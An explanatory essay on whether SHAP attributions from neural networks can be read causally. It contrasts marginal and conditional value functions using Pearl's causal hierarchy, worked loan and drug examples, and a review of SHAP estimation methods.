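# Can SHAP attributions from a neural network be read causally?

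## Observing, intervening and what a Shapley value measures

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. If a bank's neural network scores a loan applicant above the average, SHAP divides the difference among income, savings, age and the network's other inputs. In its general form, the method needs only some data and the ability to run the model, so analysts can use it on networks too large to understand by reading their weights.

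People often read SHAP attributions causally. They take a score of +12 for income to mean "a good income raised this applicant's rating by 12", and from that they easily infer "with a lower income, the rating would have dropped". Whether SHAP supports the second claim depends partly on what a lower income means, since typing a smaller figure into the form and losing a job are different events. It also depends on how to run the model when some of its inputs are missing, which every user of SHAP chooses, knowingly or not. The theory of causal models helps with the first question, and the second goes back to a formula from 1950s game theory.

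### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

Association, the lowest level, covers what we can learn about one variable by observing another, whatever the reason they go together. Observing a symptom raises the probability of a disease, and a doctor can use this without knowing which causes which. This level is written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X happens to equal x. Bareinboim and colleagues' table places supervised learning, which fits a model to predict a label from recorded inputs, at this level, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps it there.

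The middle level is intervention. Someone with a headache wants to know what will happen if they take an aspirin. Records of people who chose to take one may be misleading, because those people may have had worse headaches to begin with. The notation for intervention is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets X to x from outside.

Counterfactual questions form the top level. They concern what would have happened in a single case, whose outcome we already know, if some condition had been different. For example, if a person took aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

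A structural causal model gives all three levels an exact meaning. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as four things: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables under study; a function for each variable under study, which computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The functions can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, stresses that the equals sign in the equation for each function is not symmetrical, so rearranging the equation for Y does not show what determines X.

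In such a model, do(X = x) replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x and leaves every other function and the background distribution unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X.

Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. A player rolls both dice and records only their sum X and their difference Y. The probability that Y = 0 is 1/6, but observing X = 2 makes it certain, because both dice must show one. The intervention do(X = 2) means that the player reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The probability that Y = 0 is then still 1/6, because the report doesn't change the dice. The sum and difference carry information about each other, but neither causes the other.

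Counterfactuals require one more step than interventions, because they must use what we know about the individual. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) gives the standard procedure. First, abduction infers the individual's background variables from the observed facts. Action then changes the equations to impose the intervention, and prediction runs the changed equations with the inferred background values. The answer can differ considerably from the population average. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 25% of patients would survive if everyone took a certain drug and 40% if nobody did. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. No trial could measure that last figure directly, because we can't observe how the patients who died untreated would have fared with the drug.

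The same authors prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions on the higher levels undetermined, no matter how large the sample. Inferring what an action would do from records of what happened therefore requires assumptions about the mechanisms, which are usually written as a causal graph.

### A confounded example

A textbook example shows how much the first two levels can differ. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) imagine 700 patients who are offered a new drug, half of whom choose to take it.

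| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Let X be 1 for patients who took the drug and Y be 1 for those who recovered. Then E[Y | X = 1], the recovery rate among patients who took the drug, is 0.78, and E[Y | X = 0], the rate among those who didn't, is 0.83. Learning that a patient took the drug should therefore lower our estimate of their chance of recovery. Yet men who took the drug recovered more often than men who didn't, and the same was true of women.

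The story's explanation is that estrogen makes women less likely than men to recover, with or without the drug, and that women are much more likely to take it. Of the 343 women, 263 took the drug, compared with 87 of the 357 men. Gender is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Most of the people who took the drug are women, so their recovery rate reflects the effect of gender as well as any effect of the drug.

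To find the effect of the drug itself, Pearl and colleagues imagine giving it to everybody and then withholding it from everybody. The surgery cuts the arrow from gender to drug-taking. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the same book, they point out that two things survive the cut: the share of each gender in the population, and the recovery rate for each combination of gender and treatment. From these they derive the adjustment formula, in which z runs over the two genders:

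P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Men make up 51% of the patients. Giving everyone the drug therefore leads to a recovery rate of 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832, and withholding it from everyone leads to 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782. The drug raises recovery by five percentage points, even though in the raw comparison the recovery rate was about five points lower among patients who took it.

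The observed rate of 0.78 is also an average of 0.93 and 0.73, but with different weights. Women make up 75% of the people who chose the drug and 49% of the people under the intervention. This is because conditioning on X = 1 selects the people who chose the drug, while do(X = 1) gives the drug to everyone. Much of the argument about SHAP depends on this difference in weights.

Pearl and colleagues then keep every number in the table, but swap the headings of the two columns and replace gender with blood pressure measured after the treatment. Now the patients who take the drug recover more often overall, 83% against 78%, but less often within each blood-pressure group. This time the overall figures are the right ones to use, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure removes that benefit and leaves only the drug's toxic side effect. The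 correct analysis has changed because the causal arrow now runs from the treatment to the third variable instead of the reverse, and the table does not show which way the arrow runs.

### The Shapley value

The other ingredient of SHAP has nothing to do with causes. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of people who have earned something together should divide it. A cooperative game, in his sense, consists of n players and a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every coalition S, that is, to every subset of the players, including the empty one. The share of player i is

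φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket holds what player i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, and it has a simple meaning: if the players enter a room one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S are inside when i comes in. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

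Two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. The three can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair by arriving second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so that owner's share is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving after the left glove and before the other right one, which happens in one order, so each gets a share of 1/6. The three shares add up to 1.

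The reason to prefer this rule over others is a proof that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. The first, third and fourth appear here much as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states them.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
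- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in those games.

The number of axioms varies by author. Shapley's original version has three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, with efficiency and the dummy condition combined into one. Lundberg and Lee use a different set. Their "local accuracy" requires the scores and a base value to add up to the prediction, and "missingness" gives an absent feature a score of 0. "Consistency" requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. They build on a 1985 proof that conditions of this kind also yield only Shapley's formula.

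None of the axioms mentions a cause. They govern the division of a payoff among players once somebody has written down v.

### From a model to a game

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists three things needed to apply Shapley values to a neural network: a total payout, the players and a value function v. The first two are easy to define, but we have to choose v. The players are the features, and the payout is the prediction for the case under study, measured from a reference value, usually the average prediction.

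The value function is harder to define because it has to give the model's output for every subset S of the features "when only the features in S are known", and a model normally has no such output. A network with twenty inputs needs all twenty values to compute an output. To predict an applicant's outcome from savings alone, an analyst must fill in the other nineteen inputs or use a different model.

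Researchers have tried several rules for handling missing features. One is to retrain the model from scratch on each subset of the features, a method Lundberg and Lee describe as Shapley regression values. With twenty features, this requires about a million models. Another is to fill the gaps from a fixed baseline, such as the average applicant. Marginal SHAP fills them with values from the missing features' overall distribution and averages the outputs, whereas conditional SHAP draws the values from their distribution given the known features. Causal Shapley values use a causal graph to determine how the missing features respond to the known ones.

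The original SHAP paper contains two of these rules. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, E[f(z) | z_S], the average output of the model f over cases that share the known features. A few lines later they replace it with an average over the overall distribution, assuming that the features are independent of one another. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) attributes this replacement to the difficulty of computing conditional expectations. The two averages agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, two analysts can each run a method called SHAP on the same network and the same applicant and get different numbers. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still explicitly treats the conditional version as the standard one.

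The uniqueness proof cannot settle which of them is right, because it takes v as given and each choice of v has its own unique Shapley values. The formula is the same in every version, so the dispute over what SHAP scores mean is about v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the versions give such different results that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as an argument for any one of them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) likewise identifies how to specify the value function as the critical question.

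Sundararajan and Najmi also explain why Shapley's axioms guarantee less than they seem to. The axioms apply to the value function v, not to the model f, and v may depend on the data distribution as well as on f. The dummy axiom, for instance, gives a score of 0 to a feature that adds nothing to v. Under some value functions, a feature with no influence on f can still get a nonzero score, though readers will naturally take the axiom to rule this out.

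With two features the room for disagreement is easy to see. The formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

Under both marginal and conditional SHAP, v(∅) is the average prediction and v({1, 2}) is the actual prediction. The two methods therefore differ only in v({1}) and v({2}), the values of knowing only the first feature and only the second. The scores also add up to the same total under both methods, so this property of SHAP, called completeness, is no evidence that one has picked the right v.

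### Four questions about a changed feature

The question "What would happen if this feature were different?" can be read in at least four ways, and each can have a different answer for the same model and person.

The *input effect* is the change in the model's output when somebody alters one entry of its input and leaves the others as they are. Altering the entry is an intervention in the full sense of the do-operator, carried out on a row of numbers in a computer. Anyone who can run the model can measure the effect.

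The *upstream effect* is the change in the model's output when somebody alters a fact in the world and the other features respond to it. A person who takes a better-paid job may also save more, move house and pay off a credit card, and the inputs to the bank's model will reflect all of these changes when the person applies again. To calculate an upstream effect, one has to know how the features influence one another.

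The *outcome effect* is the change in the real outcome, not the prediction, when somebody alters a fact in the world. The bank's customer wants the loan, which depends on the prediction, but a debt counsellor cares about whether the customer can repay it.

The *internal effect* is the change in the model's output from replacing an activation, one of the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers measure it by activation patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

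### The loan model

Loan decisions are a stock illustration in this field, and Sundararajan and Najmi open with one. A very small loan model is enough to pull the four questions apart. It has two inputs, income and savings, and computes

f = 10 × savings

Income is an input but has no weight in the formula. Both features are measured as differences from the population average, so a value of 0 means average, and the average prediction is also 0. People who earn more tend to have more savings, with E[savings | income] = 0.5 × income. The applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, which gives a prediction of 30. People with that income have savings of 1 on average, so this applicant has 2 more than expected.

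We can read the input effects from the formula. Setting the income entry to 0 while leaving savings at 3 keeps the prediction at 30, whereas setting the savings entry to 0 lowers it to 0.

Income is still informative at the level of association. The average prediction is 10 among people with an income of 2 and 0 among people with an income of 0, so a bank clerk who knows only an applicant's income can guess the prediction better than one who knows nothing.

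Suppose the applicant's real income falls to 0, and the bank runs the model again after any resulting change in savings. If income drives savings, the equation behind the data is savings = 0.5 × income + U, where U stands for everything else that affects how much a person saves. The counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction gives U = 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 from the applicant's original income of 2 and savings of 3. Action sets income to 0. Prediction gives savings of 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2, and the model's output is 20. The upstream effect of losing the income is therefore a drop of 10.

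The prediction does not fall to 0, the average among people with an income of exactly 0, because the applicant still has the thrift or luck behind the extra 2. Setting everyone's income to 0, by contrast, would bring the average prediction to 0, so a counterfactual about one person can have a different result from an intervention on the whole population.

Savings may instead drive income, since savings earn interest, or a third factor, such as wealthy parents, may drive both. In either case, changing income leaves savings at 3 and the prediction at 30. All three causal explanations can produce the same records of income and savings, just as two different mechanisms could produce the drug table.

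Pearl gives a formula for linear models that covers every case. Let τ be the amount by which savings rise when somebody raises income by one unit from outside. The best estimate of what the applicant's savings would have been is their present value plus τ times the change in income, here 3 + τ × (0 − 2). The prediction after the loss of income is then 30 − 20τ, which is 20 if τ = 0.5 and 30 if τ = 0. If income drives savings and wealthy parents also add to both, τ will differ from the 0.5 in the data, and the prediction will change accordingly. Lowering real savings to 0 takes the prediction to 0 whatever the graph, because the prediction depends only on savings.

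Knowing τ is not enough to determine the outcome effect. Suppose the bank built f to predict repayment. An applicant who loses an income may well fall behind on the loan while their savings, and therefore the prediction, stay the same. Calculating the change in repayment would require another equation, for how repayment depends on income and savings. We cannot use f for this, because a formula can predict repayment well in the bank's records without containing everything that causes repayment.

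Internal effects depend on how a particular network computes f. One network might just multiply savings by 10. Another might have a hidden unit A that computes savings + income, a second unit B that computes income, and an output of 10 × (A − B). The two networks give the same output for every input. For this applicant, A is 5 and B is 2, which gives 30 as before. If we copy into B the activation it has for someone with an income of 0 and leave A unchanged, the output rises to 50. Changing the income input of the same network has no effect on the output, because A and B then change by the same amount and the changes cancel.

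## The view that SHAP measures causal effects on the model's output

A model's inputs cause its output. If a bank clerk changes the savings figure and runs the loan model again, any change in the result comes from the new figure, because nothing else changed. Several researchers conclude that SHAP scores are already causal if the analyst uses the marginal value function. Their claim is about the inputs' effect on the model's output, so it does not require knowing how income and savings influence each other in people's lives.

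### Randomising the inputs

The idea of measuring an input's causal effect on a model's output is older than SHAP. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with a classifier. Men in the data can lift heavier weights on average, so gender and lifting ability are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. The classifier approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's approvals by 20%. The classifier therefore relies on lifting ability rather than gender, which matters legally because the company might defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

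The random replacement counts as an intervention because it ignores the woman's other entries and so breaks the correlation with them. Datta and colleagues call the resulting change the feature's quantitative input influence. To compare it with measures of association, they trained pairs of classifiers, one with gender among its inputs and one without. For a logistic regression that predicts income from US census data, the correlation between gender and the output barely changed, from 0.218 with gender as an input to 0.215 without it. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. It had to be 0 without gender as an input, because a program can't respond to an entry it never receives.

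Changing one feature at a time can miss its influence. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age or wealth alone has no effect. Similarly, among 19,537 people in the census data, more than half had no single feature whose replacement could change their classification. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise sets of features, drawing the values in each set jointly from the data, and use the Shapley formula to average the effect of adding each feature to a set.

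A classifier put one man in the census data in the low-income group despite his large capital gains. His Shapley scores were most negative for marital status, relationship and education, rather than for ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected.

These scores equal marginal SHAP values. Datta and colleagues start with the person's full row and randomise its features in turn, whereas marginal SHAP starts with random rows and sets their features to the person's values in turn. Both methods average over all orders of the features, so reversing the order doesn't change the result.

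### Separating true features from inputs

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) put the argument in Pearl's terms, and say that Datta and colleagues' work already contains all of the argument's ideas, at least implicitly. Their main step is to represent each feature by two variables, the true feature (such as the applicant's actual income) and the input (the number somebody enters into the algorithm). The two are normally equal, but the person entering the number can make them differ.

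The causal graph has an arrow from each true feature to its input and from each input to the output Y. The true features may influence one another or share causes in any way. No arrow runs from one input to another, because setting the value of one input does not change the others.

Let T be the set of features that SHAP treats as known, and R the set of all other features. The intervention do(X_T = x_T) removes the arrows into the inputs in T in the causal graph and sets these inputs to their values in the case being explained. The output is then f(x_T, X_R), which still varies with the inputs in R.

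We now need the distribution of X_R after the intervention. Before it, X_T and X_R were correlated only because their true features were. The intervention changes no true feature, and no arrow leads from X_T to X_R, so X_R keeps its overall distribution, including any correlations among the features in R. Averaging over that distribution gives

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ f(x_T, x_R) × P(X_R = x_R) = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

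where the sum runs over the possible values of the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. The middle expression is the adjustment formula from the drug example, with the remaining inputs in place of gender. Conditional SHAP uses the weights P(X_R = x_R | X_T = x_T) instead, which corresponds to looking only at the patients who chose the drug.

For the loan model, v({income}) is the model's average output after the bank overwrites the income entry on every applicant's form with 2 and leaves the other entries alone. Nobody's real income changes, so it does not matter whether income drives savings or the reverse.

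The argument covers only effects on the model's output, because Janzing and colleagues use Y to mean the number that the model computes, not anything outside the computer. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause more drownings.

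### Two worked examples

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the choice of value function with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. The two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions are as follows.

| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
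| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal averages differ only in the third row. If we observe that the second feature is 1, we know that the first is 1 too, so the conditional average is 1. Setting the second input to 1 doesn't change the first, so the marginal average stays at 1/2.

With the conditional value function, the two-player Shapley formula gives the second feature a score of ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4, and the first feature also gets 1/4. With the marginal value function, the second feature gets ½ × (½ − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 and the first gets 1/2. Both pairs add up to 1/2, the prediction minus the average prediction, but only the marginal function gives 0 to the feature that the model ignores.

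*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* explains the conditional scores by combining two causal assumptions. If the first feature caused the second, and we counted all of its effects, the scores would be (1/2, 0). If the second caused the first, they would be (0, 1/2). With two features, conditional SHAP gives the average of these two results, here (1/4, 1/4). The paper objects that this treats a correlation as a causal effect that may not exist.

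In the loan example, the average prediction is 0. Overwriting everyone's income entry with 2 leaves the average at 0, while overwriting everyone's savings entry with 3 raises it to 30, whatever their income. Income therefore gets a marginal score of 0 and savings a marginal score of 30. These scores match the input effects of setting each entry to its average, but not the upstream effect of losing the income, which was a drop of 10 if income drives savings.

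For any linear model, the marginal score of feature j is αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), its coefficient times its difference from the average. Setting that entry to its average would lower the output by exactly this amount. In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing one entry can depend on the others, and the marginal score is an average of many such effects, including some on rows in which most entries come from other people.

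### The definition and the approximation

Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional definition in Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper and endorse the marginal average, which that paper used only as an approximation. They wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. When features are correlated, they argue, more accurate estimates move the scores away from the inputs' effects on the model's output. They also note that the SHAP software's explainer for tree models had by then switched to marginal expectations.

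Lundberg and Lee soon moved some way towards this position. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020), they and two co-authors wrote the marginal value function as v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)] and called it "interventional", in contrast to the "observational" conditional version. They recommended the interventional version for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself, and the observational version for some others.

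The name "interventional" is accurate for changes to the model's inputs, but it can easily suggest interventions in people's lives. The term is also used in other ways. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), an "interventional baseline" draws the missing features from p(x′ | do(x_S)) according to the causal structure of the data, which is the idea behind causal Shapley values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) attributes the difference between causal Shapley values and the approach of Janzing and colleagues to the causal graph, since only Janzing and colleagues separate real features from model inputs.

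*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Datta and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi as sources for the observational approach, but Chen and colleagues list them as supporters of the interventional one. Readers therefore have to check which distribution a paper uses for the missing features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey propose that every study report its value function and reference values along with the scores.

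### The choice of baseline

An input's effect is always measured against some other input, so even a purely marginal analysis requires choosing what to compare with. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish Baseline Shapley, which fills the missing entries from one fixed row, from Random Baseline Shapley, which averages the results over many rows. Random Baseline Shapley is the same as marginal SHAP when those rows are drawn from the data.

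Using a fixed row as the baseline lets the analyst choose the comparison. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets a score of 0, and the other scores explain how the model's output for the applicant differs from its output for a comparable person of the same age. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model f itself, rather than only about the value function. It therefore always gives 0 to an input that f ignores, and so does its average over several baselines.

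Averaging can give two features different scores even when their values are equal and the model treats them identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the input (2, 2), the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, so with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, because a value of 2 is unusual for the second feature and common for the first. The scores explain why the output differs from the average, and the second feature accounts for most of that difference.

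### How SHAP works on a neural network

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so computing exact Shapley values for an image is infeasible. Practical methods approximate them, and they differ in how closely they carry out the intervention in the theory.

KernelSHAP, from the original paper, works on any model. It samples coalitions of features. For each one, it keeps the explained case's values for the features in the coalition, fills the other entries from a set of background rows, runs the network on these mixed rows and averages the outputs. It then fits a linear model, φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, to the averages, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 if not. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP scores, provided that the regression gives a coalition of size s out of M features the weight

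(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and each pair has a weight of 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. KernelSHAP really does overwrite inputs and observe the result, so with enough samples its scores converge on the marginal values for the chosen background rows.

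Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the network's structure. It computes SHAP values for small components, such as a single activation function, and divides each value by the difference between the component's input and that input's average to get a multiplier, much like a slope. It then passes the multipliers backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Instead of running the network on a separate mixed row for every coalition, Deep SHAP approximates the results of those runs by treating the network as roughly linear and its inputs as independent.

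Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer, so its scores can depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The true Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two networks give the same output for every input, so the difference between their scores can't reflect a difference in the inputs' effects.

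Gradient-based explainers build on integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to the explained case and adds up how steeply the output changes with each input along the way. The SHAP software's version averages over baselines drawn from background data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we cut each feature's change into many tiny steps and treat every step as a player, the Shapley values approach the integrated gradients. The intervention is therefore a gradual change of all the inputs at once, whereas KernelSHAP switches each entry completely from one value to another. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

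For text and images, the SHAP software also has a partition explainer, which arranges words or image regions in a hierarchy and hides whole groups at a time. This takes fewer model runs but restricts which coalitions it tests, so the scores are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The explainer typically replaces hidden words with a mask token and hidden image regions with a blur or a plain colour. This replacement is the intervention, and the placeholder is the baseline.

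### Masks in language and vision models

Recent work on multimodal models mostly uses such placeholders. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) applied the SHAP library to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as a player and sampled 5,000 coalitions. They replaced hidden frames with black ones and hidden words with whitespace. The payoff was the model's raw score for each answer letter.

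For the model LLaVA-Video on 50 questions about first-person videos, the answer options accounted for 70% of the summed absolute scores, and the video and the question accounted for 15% each.

Pollard and Wray also intervened more directly, by masking each part of the input completely and measuring accuracy. Without the video, LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell from 72% to 46%. Without the question, it rose to 76%, a gain of only two correct answers. The video and the question each had a 15% SHAP share, yet removing them had very different effects. The SHAP values could still be correct, because accuracy is a different outcome from a raw score, and adding absolute values hides whether a part helps or hurts. But the video's share was not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

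*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and lip movements, likewise masks the missing features and runs the model once per coalition, without averaging over a background distribution. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reduces the game to two players, the image and the text, in a vision-language model. It replaces one or both with padding embeddings, which are the vectors the model uses for empty positions, and records the drop D in the log-probability of the model's original answer. The image's score is then

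φ(image) = ½ × D(image) + ½ × [ D(both) − D(text) ]

This takes only four versions of the input, including the original, so the Shapley value is exact.

All these scores are causal in Janzing and colleagues' sense, because the researchers change the input and observe the output. Each measures the effect of replacing real content with a black frame, a space or a padding vector, and a model may respond oddly to inputs that were rare in its training data.

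### Tests with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also tested their view numerically on linear models. They took the correct attribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) and measured how far marginal and conditional scores were from it. They computed the marginal scores with KernelSHAP and the conditional scores with the R package SHAPR.

The first experiments used simulated, correlated Gaussian data. In those with three features, one feature had a coefficient of 0, and the researchers drew the other two coefficients at random in each of 1,000 runs. In those with ten features, three had a coefficient of 0. Another experiment used the Human Activity Recognition data, which contain 10,299 records, each with 561 measurements from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four measurements at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained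 the model's output for a random record. They report that the marginal scores were closer to the correct attributions.

This result was inevitable because the formula used as the correct answer is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, which Lundberg and Lee had given in 2017. An exact marginal calculation would have no error, and the small errors in the experiments come from estimating averages from samples. The experiments show that conditional scores can be far from marginal ones on real data, but not which are right.

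A test by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score and replaced the values of up to ten features, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP scores than when it used conditional ones. But logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score equals the drop from setting it to its average, and no other ranking could have lowered the log odds faster.

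The test confirms that marginal scores identify which entries to change on the form, but it does not measure the upstream or outcome effects of changing the facts behind those entries.

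## The view that attributions should follow how the data are distributed

Marginal SHAP gives income a score of 0 in the loan model, even though knowing an applicant's income makes the prediction easier to guess. Supporters of conditional SHAP think the score should reflect this information. They also object that marginal SHAP combines one person's entries with another's, which can produce impossible combinations. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, which favours marginal SHAP, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driver's licence.

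### The case for conditional SHAP

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps Lundberg and Lee's original value function, which is the average prediction among people who share the known features. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess at the prediction that uses only those features. Aas and colleagues regard the marginal version as an approximation to this average, which is bad when features are correlated.

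Their example is a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Many features overlap, such as the average and maximum number of daily transactions, so the researchers summed the scores within groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue more generally that attributions should depend only on a network's output for feature combinations that can actually occur (the data manifold), since training leaves its behaviour on other combinations uncontrolled. If a loan form lists both monthly and annual income, the second entry is always twelve times the first. A network can use either entry, or a mixture, and give every real applicant the same prediction. Conditional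 scores are identical for all these networks, but marginal scores differ because the mixed rows break the twelve-to-one rule.

They also show that if f gives the true probability of an outcome y, then v(S) equals P(y | x_S), and each feature's conditional score measures how well it predicts y. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. Conditional SHAP therefore belongs to the association level of Pearl's hierarchy.

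### Estimating the conditional averages

Marginal SHAP needs only random rows from the data, but conditional SHAP needs rows that match the applicant on every known feature, and a dataset may contain none. Aas and colleagues propose several ways to estimate conditional SHAP without exact matches.

The simplest is to assume that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The missing features R then have the conditional mean

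μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ contains the features' averages and Σ their variances and covariances. With one known and one missing feature this is an ordinary regression line, like the loan example's 0.5 × income. A similar formula gives the spread around the mean. The analyst draws values for the missing features from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption: each feature keeps its own observed distribution, however skewed, and only the dependence between features is Gaussian.

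The kernel method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each training row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the row's distance from the explained case on the known features. With a small σ, only a few close rows count and the estimate is noisy. With a very large σ, all rows count equally and the result is marginal SHAP. Close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows, so Aas and colleagues also tried using the kernel method for up to three known features and the Gaussian method for more.

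In a simulation with ten skewed features, the combined method had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for KernelSHAP. But the researchers measured these errors against exact conditional scores, so the simulation, like the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, tests how well a method matches a target that its designers had already chosen.

Frye and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their generative method trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each row into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the row from them. A second encoder learns to infer the hidden numbers from the known features alone, so the method can generate plausible values for the other features. Their supervised method trains a surrogate network to predict the original model's output from partly masked inputs. The conditional average minimises squared error, so training the surrogate on that error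 pushes its output towards v(S). The surrogate was more accurate on all four datasets, but it works for only one model, while the generative method works for any model that uses the same data.

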